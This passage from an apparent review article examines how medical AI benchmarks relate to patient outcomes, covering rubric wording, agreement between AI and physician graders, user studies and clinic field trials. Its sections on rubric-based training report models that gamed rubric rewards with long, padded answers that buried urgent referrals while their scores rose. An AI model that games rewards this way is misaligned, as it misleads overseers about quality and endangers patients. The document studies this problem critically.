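Scores also depend on how physicians word their criteria. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, studied criteria that bundle several requirements together. Suppose a criterion awards 6 points for naming at least one of three warning signs. An answer that names one sign gets all 6 points. If we split the criterion into three worth 2 points each, the same answer gets 2. If the original criterion instead required all three signs, splitting it would raise the score of an answer that names two from 0 to 4.

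Dixit and Hosseini split the bundled criteria in HealthBench Professional and regraded the same answers. In the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the answering model and the grader, while splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points. The effects were much smaller over the whole benchmark, where splitting every bundle lowered the scores of six models by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one grader and 0.6 to 2.2 under another, and did not change the models' ranking.

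These results show that a choice of wording can change a score by as much as the difference between one model and its successor. They do not show that the split version is better, because one warning sign might be reason enough to send a patient to hospital, in which case the physician was right to give full points for it.

Having AI write the criteria changes scores much more. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same instructions and sample answers that the oncology fellows received and asked it to write criteria for the same questions. Scores rose by an average of 17.9 points, though 18 of the 22 models moved by no more than one place in the ranking.

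A stable ranking may be enough for a hospital that only wants to pick the better of two models, if the criteria reward the right things, but it is not enough for a regulator who sets a minimum score. If the minimum were 80, o3 and Grok-4 would pass under the fellows' criteria and GPT-5, at 78.4, would fail. Under the AI-written criteria, even the best open-source model would pass if its score rose by the average amount, from 66.3 to about 84, although its advice would be no safer.

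The same problem affects the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain in score that predicts a benefit to patients. The threshold can change when new criteria raise some scores more than others, and scores near the maximum have little room to rise. Grok-4 gained 14.8 points from the AI-written criteria, less than the average, and reached 95.2. A ten-point gap between two strong models under one set of criteria could be five points under another, so researchers would need to re-estimate the threshold whenever the criteria changed.

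### How far graders agree with physicians

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest comparison of AI graders with physicians. Its dataset, GRAND-ROUNDS, consists of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The table gives the share of answers on which a grader's score was close to the physicians' score. "Close" means within one point on a five-point scale for the published cases and the emergency diagnoses, and within 10% of the maximum for the other tasks. PrecepTron is a smaller model that Buckley and colleagues trained on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task.

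| Task | Physicians with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for difficult published cases | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% |
| Emergency department diagnoses | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% |

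No general-purpose model matched the physicians as a grader on every task. Gemini gave the diagnostic reasoning answers an average score of 74%, while Claude gave the same answers 57%. A grader that is equally harsh on everyone would not distort a comparison between two models, and Buckley and colleagues found no systematic tendency for graders to favour their own answers on the four tasks where they tested for it. But harshness varied with the task. Claude scored the published cases 17 points lower than physicians did and the emergency diagnoses 4 points higher. A minimum score that suits one grader and task could therefore be far too strict or too lenient for another.

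Training PrecepTron's base model on physicians' scores brought its scoring closer to theirs on all five tasks, but also made it reflect their preferences, including any faults in how they score. Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to grade answers that GPT-5 gave after reading only the first few words of a case. On all four diagnostic reasoning cases, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points from 50 or fewer tokens (word fragments). In one case, the patient had infective endocarditis, a dangerous heart infection, but GPT-5 did not include it in its list of three diagnoses. Most of the rubric's points were for reasoning, so an answer could score well while missing the disease.

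Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion too. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the 60,896 judgments that OpenAI had collected to test its grader. When physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion, their verdicts were split in 22.5% of cases, and in 26% when the criterion was about emergency referrals. The oncology fellows in *PanCanBench* also disagreed often. The two who graded the same answers had a kappa of 0.518, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI grader's average kappa with the fellows was 0.528.

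Much of this disagreement between physicians should average out over thousands of conversations. Differences in how strict physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 82% was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Benchmark authors could reduce disagreement a little by supplying missing facts.

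### Rubric scores against a checkable answer

Medical advice can rarely be judged right or wrong with certainty, but biology offers a cleaner test. In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents raw data on single cells from published studies and asked them for specific scientific conclusions. The 21 tasks included identifying which immune cells react to a tumour. A run passed only if its final answer exactly matched a conclusion that the researchers had reproduced from the data. Four AI graders also scored each run against a rubric that gave credit for important steps in the analysis.

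Only 125 of 1,068 runs passed. Passing runs had an average rubric score of 75.9% and failing runs 58.7%, and a randomly chosen passing run would outscore a randomly chosen failing run 77% of the time. But among the tenth of runs with the highest rubric scores, only 47 of 106 passed, so more than half reached the wrong conclusion.

The four graders agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.90 between their scores. But the scores were a weak guide to which answers were correct, since their correlation with passing was only 0.29. Part of the gap arises because so few runs passed, which limits how high the second correlation could be.

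Rubric scores could also favour the wrong system. Claude Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher average rubric score in a software framework called PI than in Claude Code, but it passed fewer runs in PI (13 of 63) than in Claude Code (16 of 63). The difference in passes could be due to chance, but Diks and colleagues decided to rank the systems by their final answers and use rubric scores only to diagnose where an analysis went wrong.

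## What happens when models are trained on rubric scores

Developers can use rubrics to train models as well as to test them, and training on rubric scores can break an earlier relationship between scores and patient outcomes. Suppose that patients have so far had better outcomes with higher-scoring models. If developers raised those scores by improving the models' medical knowledge, the advice probably also improved on points that the criteria don't cover. Training on the score itself favours any change that raises it, including changes that don't help patients.

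Training a model on rubric scores can make those scores a less reliable guide to patient outcomes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The problem may be worse for AI models than for drugs, because training changes the model in response to its scores, whereas measuring a drug's effect on a marker doesn't change the drug.

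### From verdicts to a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. An AI grader decides which criteria each answer meets.
3. A weighted sum turns the verdicts into one number per answer, called the reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

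A made-up example shows what a model can learn when trained on a weighted sum. A mother writes that her feverish child has become hard to wake, and the model produces a short answer and a long one.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to go to hospital now | 8 | met | not met |
| Names other warning signs | 4 | met | met |
| Advises small, frequent drinks | 4 | not met | met |
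| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | not met | met |
| Lists common causes of fever | 3 | not met | met |
| Reward from a weighted sum | | 12 ÷ 22 = 0.55 | 14 ÷ 22 = 0.64 |
| Reward with grouped criteria | | 12 ÷ 22 = 0.55 | 10 ÷ 22 = 0.45 |

Training on a weighted sum makes the long answer more likely, even though it leaves the child at home. An answer that met all five criteria would score higher than either, but the model learns to get the easy points sooner. If it gets better at recognising urgent cases and gives the referral 10 percentage points more often, its average score rises by 0.8 points. If it simply writes more and raises its chance of meeting each of the last three criteria from 30% to 90%, its average score rises by 6 points.

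The last row puts the first two criteria in one group and the other three in another. An answer gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Giving the warning signs without the referral therefore earns nothing, and the short answer now scores highest.

### A higher score and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether models learn to collect easy points in this way. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with about 30 criteria each. Training took 300 steps. Each step used 64 questions with eight answers per question, so the grader judged more than 150,000 answers in total.

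The researchers then measured two scores on HealthBench conversations that were not in the training data. The first, rubric coverage, is the ordinary HealthBench score, whose criteria resemble the training criteria. The second uses HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which they kept out of training. One of these criteria is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

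Averaged over three training runs, rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the held-out score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B's held-out score fell similarly, from 62.5 to 29.5. Judged only by the ordinary HealthBench score, both models would have appeared to give better advice after training.

In one test conversation, the user's only message was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One requires a referral that is brief and direct enough not to distract the user from seeking care. The other requires the model either to ask for the information it needs to judge the urgency or to explain what to do in each likely situation.

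The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it. It was therefore possible to see before any training that a model could raise its reward by dropping the key advice and adding a medical term.

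### How much the weighted sum explains

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long, so length is an obvious possible explanation. The researchers tested this and other explanations by retraining the model with one change at a time.

| Training | Rubric coverage | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
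| Weighted sum, triple weight for critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, and neither did giving critical criteria more weight, the remedy the made-up example might suggest. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. The preferred method also rewrites each group as a short description with a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. It did slightly better than grouping alone, but its held-out score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's. One reason is that the reward still adds up the groups, so extra material still increases it.

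Asking the grader for one overall score worked about as well as the all-or-nothing rule, so the rule itself may not matter much. These alternatives all stop rewarding each criterion separately. Most of the loss remains under all of them, so the weighted sum can explain only part of it.

In another control, the researchers trained the model to imitate example answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. The held-out score rose to 66.3 and rubric coverage also rose, but the model did worse on a medical exam. Using rubrics to select examples may therefore be safer than rewarding a model directly for every point.

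The size of the fall depends on the grader. On the held-out criteria, scores fell by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores above, by 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, and by only 8 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader. A developer who tests a model with a grader from the same family as its training grader could therefore miss most of the fall. Overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades agreed with physicians' grades almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on an F1 measure), but the gap was wider on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

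These were small models, AI graders judged single replies, and no patients took part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores between 94 and 97 on the physician-consensus criteria for five larger models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI used a different set-up, so these scores are not comparable with Qwen's, but they show no similar collapse.

### More complete and less accurate

A fall in quality could come from a grader that makes mistakes or from a rubric that leaves things out. To separate the two, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak grader or a strong one. Every 25 training steps, three stronger AI models rechecked the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three judged unmet grew from 39% to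 65% with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

But better grading did not solve the problem. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of medical questions. When they judged the answers without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated particular qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change on medical test questions | Change on HealthBench |
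|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training with the strong grader raised the model's HealthBench score from 21.4 to 31.6, but the judges considered its answers slightly worse. A gain of that size might persuade a hospital to switch models.

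Mahmoud and colleagues think the losses come from what the rubrics reward. In their training data, 90% of the points were for including something and only 9% for being correct or avoiding a fault. For HealthBench the figures are 76% and 23%, which may be why the losses there were smaller. As answers to the same question met more criteria, they also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed, so the model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

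The judges' overall preference calls for some caution because they were told to score an answer that lists many items with several errors below a shorter, accurate one, which counts against the trained model's style. Each set-up also had only one training run. Still, the results agree with those of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, in which two judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model on medical questions.

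### A more favourable result

Training on rubrics doesn't always produce longer answers or lower scores on other criteria. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed HealthBench criteria for health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes, into 29 reusable ones. An AI model selects the relevant criteria for each question, about 11 on average. These serve both as instructions in the prompt and as the training reward.

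The researchers tested the trained models against human-written criteria for individual cases. On HealthBench's health data tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 34.5 when trained with Health-SCORE, 32.1 with criteria that an AI wrote for each question, and 27.8 with a single generic criterion. Health-SCORE also did best of the three on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark that comes from a different source and emphasizes safety more. The average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 364.

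Yang and colleagues also added up verdicts on separate criteria, so summing doesn't have to produce bloated answers. The content of their criteria may explain the difference. One penalises long or redundant answers, and another penalises harmful advice. A third works much like a group of criteria, because it is met only if the answer is both factually correct and complete enough to be helpful and safe.

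The training criteria came from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the HealthBench result is not fully independent. CSEDB is the better test, but an AI model graded the answers on both. The researchers warn that shorter answers don't rule out other shortcuts, such as stock phrases and needless disclaimers.

### What developers disclose about rubrics and length

Among the five models in the GPT-5.5 system card, GPT-5.1 had the highest HealthBench score before OpenAI adjusted for length (64.2) and the lowest afterward (50.9). OpenAI describes the adjustment as part of testing. In the card's section on training, it discusses reinforcement learning only in general terms and doesn't mention health rubrics or a length penalty.

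OpenAI also says that physicians reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and that their feedback becomes rubrics that help researchers measure quality. It does not disclose there whether it also uses these rubrics as a training reward, which a hospital would need to know to interpret the scores.

The length adjustment can change which model scores higher. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports adjusted HealthBench Hard scores of 25.3 for KMed-31B and 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Reversing the adjustment gives roughly 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would put the smaller model slightly ahead.

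The size of the length penalty can also determine whether a model's score improves at all. In *MeditronFO* (2026), further training of a 70-billion-parameter model raised its HealthBench score by 10.0 points and made its answers 1,810 characters longer. A penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters reduced the gain to 4.6 points. OpenAI's penalty for this benchmark is 2.99 points per 500 characters, which would deduct about 10.8 points for the extra length and leave no gain.

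Developers can also tune a system to a benchmark's length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents work on a case and are instructed to aim for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters, because HealthBench Professional penalizes length. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. The shorter answers may be more readable, but the developers chose the range from benchmark scores, not by asking what length clinicians or patients find useful.

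Even a well-chosen penalty addresses only one easy way to gain points. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found that asking two models for more detail raised their rubric scores, so penalising length makes sense. But the shorter answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* were hardly any better on the held-out criteria.

### Criteria that stay out of training

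A validated link between score and outcome therefore depends on how developers raised the score. Suppose earlier trials had found that gains in HealthBench score reliably predicted gains in health, but had tested only models that were not trained on rubrics. Researchers relying on those trials would have expected Qwen3-4B's 5.5-point gain to improve health, even though the model had become worse at giving clear advice about urgent care. Researchers need to check the link again when a developer starts training on rubrics or changes the criteria, the grader or the method for combining verdicts.

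A useful held-out test has to differ from training in what it measures, not only in its conversations. For example, it could measure whether the urgent advice comes first or whether the claims are true. Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B were not trained on HealthBench, yet both models' HealthBench scores rose as other measures of quality fell, because the benchmark's criteria reward much the same things as the training criteria did.

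Developers will also have good reasons to train on the held-out criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that the held-out score rose from 26.0 to 34.2, with no loss of coverage, when the weighted sum included a criterion about answering the question and staying in scope. The paper does not count this as part of its method, because the new criterion nearly repeated the held-out test. A developer who makes the same change may well improve the advice, but will then need new held-out criteria to check whether it improved. Repeatedly choosing between versions of a model by their held-out scores causes the same problem more slowly, so some criteria should stay unused until the developer has settled on a final version.

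## What people do with the advice

Even a rubric score that perfectly measured the quality of advice would predict patient outcomes only if better advice led to better decisions. Many people now ask an AI model before deciding what to do. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI triage advice, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41%, or about one in eight US adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

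It is less clear how many people follow the advice. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 63 people who had used chatbots for health information. Thirty said they had followed the advice and 12 said they had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than those for search engines or health websites. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

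For predicting outcomes, it matters more whether people follow good advice more often than bad advice. *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. People can therefore be selective when the reasoning is visibly weak, but a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph has no visible weakness.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ordinary people use medical advice from AI. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems someone might notice at home. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

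The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right care about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

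The margin of error on each comparison with the control group is roughly 6 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in the choice of care. These models could also offer only limited help. Someone who copied Llama 3's own choices would have been right only 49% of the time.

Although Bean and colleagues did not set out to validate a surrogate, their experiment contains several model contrasts:

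| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | |
| Model mentions one when talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | |
| Relevant conditions named per user's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

When tested without users, GPT-4o chose the right care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. Judging from the published test statistics, the users of each model were within about 2 points of the control group, so the observed gap between the two models' users was at most about 4 points. For naming relevant conditions, the models ranked differently when tested alone, in conversation, and by their users' answers. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant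 conditions.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, and three models are too few to estimate a trial-level association. The researchers also scored the models working alone on accuracy rather than with a rubric, since HealthBench did not exist when they collected their data in 2024. Still, a hospital that chose GPT-4o over Llama 3 for its 16-point lead would have had little reason to expect patients to make better decisions.

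### Where the right answer got lost

In about three conversations out of ten, the model never mentioned a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

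The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Even when a relevant condition came up in the conversation, users often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so users were barely better than chance at identifying the relevant ones. The scoring may exaggerate the problem, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and an answer with fewer conditions had fewer chances to match.

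A rubric can reward a model for asking about symptoms the user didn't mention or for putting the most important point first. But HealthBench grades a single reply, so it can't show whether the user would have answered the question or remembered the point.

### AI models in the role of patients

A developer could try to solve this by having an AI model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tested the idea by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. In 300 conversations, the simulated users did much better than real people, choosing the right care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

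The simulated users were also too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right care or none did. When simulated users did 10 points better at choosing care on one scenario than on another, real users did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real users' performance.

Scores on multiple-choice exam questions predicted users' results no better. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer in the experiment. Newer models may play patients more realistically, but researchers would have to compare them with real users to find out.

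### Splitting the gap in two

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used data from this experiment to estimate how much of the gap a better benchmark could close. They started with the models' accuracy at naming conditions and made the test more realistic one step at a time:

| Test | Accuracy | Loss at this step |
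|---|---|---|
| Doctor's full description in one message | 95% | |
| User's own description in one message | 83% | 12 points |
| User's full conversation with the model | 64% | 19 points |
| User's final answer | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues attribute the first two losses, which total 31 points, to the form of the test, which a benchmark could improve by using real people's messages and longer conversations. They attribute the other 30 points to what users do with the answers, which no benchmark can measure. They conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half the gap, and propose "BenchmarkCards" to document a benchmark's assumptions.

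The distinction between the two kinds of loss is useful, but the even split between them is much less certain. Raman and colleagues calculated the last 30 points by subtraction, not by changing how users make decisions and measuring the effect. Those points therefore include anything else that differs between a model's conversation and a user's answer, such as users' habit of listing only one or two conditions.

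The split also depends on the order of the steps. Users' final answers were right about 53% as often as the models' conversations (34 ÷ 64). If this ratio also held when the models received the doctors' full descriptions, counting users' decisions first would reduce accuracy from 95% to about 50%, a loss of 45 points. Switching to the users' own conversations would account for the remaining 16 points. In that order, users' decisions explain almost three quarters of the gap instead of half.

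Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the path, and offer it as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first. They add that the order of the first two steps doesn't affect their combined loss, which is true only if both come before the user's decision. The middle figure of 64% is also uncertain, because Bean and colleagues' own search of the conversations found a relevant condition in 69% on average, which would make the two losses 26 and 35 points.

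A larger limitation is that the 61-point gap is in naming conditions, while a patient's care depends more directly on where they go for help. On that choice, the models alone were right about 56% of the time and people using them 43%, a gap of only 13 points. Neither gap measures the AI's benefit, because neither compares people who used it with people who didn't.

### Newer models and real symptoms

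All three models in the experiment are old, and GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users will do better too.

There seems to be no comparable published randomised trial of the public's decisions with a 2026 model. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial that Huazhong University of Science and Technology completed in July 2025, enrolled 6,360 people and compared DeepSeek with a search engine. It was almost five times as large as Bean and colleagues' experiment, but its results do not seem to be public yet.

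*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, but the test involved no human users. According to the Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that people are supposed to give the chatbot more context through follow-up questions, not rely on a single response. This objection is reasonable, and it is also a good reason to test the product with people.

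Models' answers don't necessarily become much more cautious when information is missing. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. A model identified 5.2% of cases as too early to decide when the patient's history was complete, and just 13.8% when only 20% of the information was available.

Developers can instruct a model to ask more questions, and the best evidence that this helps comes from Google. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss their own symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

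Some participants later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five diagnoses. Accuracy was about 28% higher on average when the chatbot interviewed participants, and each of the four interview versions did significantly better than the user-led version. A fixed list of standard medical questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own. This was true even though the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, also an old model.

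Better interviewing could therefore recover some of the information people leave out. But Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbot's diagnosis, not what people did about it, and the comparison covers only participants who saw a clinician and reported the result.

Another Google experiment, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered 5,960 US adults either a basic chatbot or one of two versions designed to prepare them for a medical appointment. Users of the specialised versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. They answered a survey immediately after the conversation, so the results can't show whether their appointments went differently.

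### A hospital where the advice changed care

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, that followed patients into their appointments. When patients booked online, the researchers randomly gave half of them access to a chatbot. The main analysis compares patients with and without access who saw the same doctors, across 11,666 completed visits in June and early July 2025.

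The chatbot was far more cautious about medicines than about tests. It attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without any warning 94.5% of the time. Patients' care moved in the same directions:

| | Without access | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a prescription | 87% | −4.6 points |
| Visits with a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points |

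Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access. If the invitation had no effect on the other visits, using the chatbot reduced the chance of a prescription by about 27 percentage points and raised the chance of a test by 16.

This is much stronger evidence that advice can change care than people's reports of having followed it. The same advice could still change care in one clinic and not in another, because the effect was concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input and mostly absent among those who emphasised their own authority.

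It is unclear whether the patients were better off. Doctors in China often overprescribe, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but some of the drugs not prescribed may have been necessary, and some of the extra tests may have been useless. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. This difference was marginally significant and could mean that they recovered or that they went elsewhere. In a survey with a 13% response rate, they also said they were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice.

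A rubric that rewarded drug warnings and test suggestions would have scored this chatbot highly. The score would have correctly predicted a change in care without showing whether the change was good for patients.

### Clinicians and harmful advice

Medical training should help people judge an AI model's suggestions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases with or without a model. Those with a model got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for those without. The students probably knew better than Bean and colleagues' participants which details to mention, and they didn't have to get those details from a real patient.

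Results for clinicians are more mixed. The meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that documentation improved when clinicians used AI, but that factual error rates remained at about 26 to 36%. Clinicians with AI did not always do better than AI alone.

The most detailed evidence on which advice clinicians adopt comes from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied a button in the clinics' medical records that sent a patient's notes to GPT-4o and returned suggestions (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 2026). Clinicians used it in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations, comparing the notes before and after the clinician saw the suggestions.

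The reviewers judged that GPT-4o's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of consultations, but they found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%), most often an inappropriate drug. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42, a total of 67 (58%). Sivanathan and colleagues give 59%, apparently by adding two rounded percentages. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result.

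Clinicians adopted helpful advice less readily. They reduced or removed a risk in their original notes in 118 consultations. Agweyu and colleagues report this as 22% of the cases where the advice was beneficial, but the 22% seems to be a share of all the consultations whose first notes raised a safety concern. The share is about 25% (118 of 480) among only those where the reviewers thought the advice was helpful.

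Clinicians were more than twice as likely to adopt harmful advice as helpful advice, but inertia may explain much of the difference, since they changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of consultations. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the cases with major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "adopts" such advice by doing nothing, whereas adopting helpful advice usually requires a change of plan.

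The two explanations have different implications for rubric scores. If clinicians really follow 58% of harmful recommendations and 22% of helpful ones, removing 100 harmful recommendations would improve care in 58 cases, while adding 100 helpful ones would improve it in only 22. Scores from a rubric that gives equal points for both would then be a misleading guide to which model is better for patients. But if the harmful recommendations mostly endorse mistakes that clinicians have already made, removing them would often leave the mistakes in place. Correcting them would require the model to object and the clinician to accept the objection.

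The reviewers' judgments are also uncertain. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns, and a second reviewer checked only a tenth of the consultations. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show whether the 118 improvements and 67 harmful adoptions made care better overall. The same team has since run a randomised trial of AI support for clinicians, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026).

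## Field trials: expert ratings against laboratory tests and patient outcomes

Hospital admissions and deaths are rare among patients at ordinary clinics, so researchers who test AI there often ask clinicians to rate patients' records or care plans instead. These expert ratings are a more direct measure than rubric scores because they concern the care of real people, but they are still surrogates and could improve without anyone getting healthier. Two studies in Kenya and one in Nigeria also collected patient outcomes or laboratory tests, so the ratings can be compared with them.

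### Fewer errors in the notes at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and are not doctors, see most of the patients. Penda's AI tool, AI Consult, began as the button that Agweyu and colleagues studied. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version, also based on GPT-4o, that checks the notes automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section. It shows a green light for no concern, yellow for moderate concern and red for critical concern. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can still ignore the advice.

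*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the new version of the tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic, and the rest worked without it. 108 physicians then read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated four aspects of care from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

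| | Reduction in errors with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult averted one treatment error for every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it.

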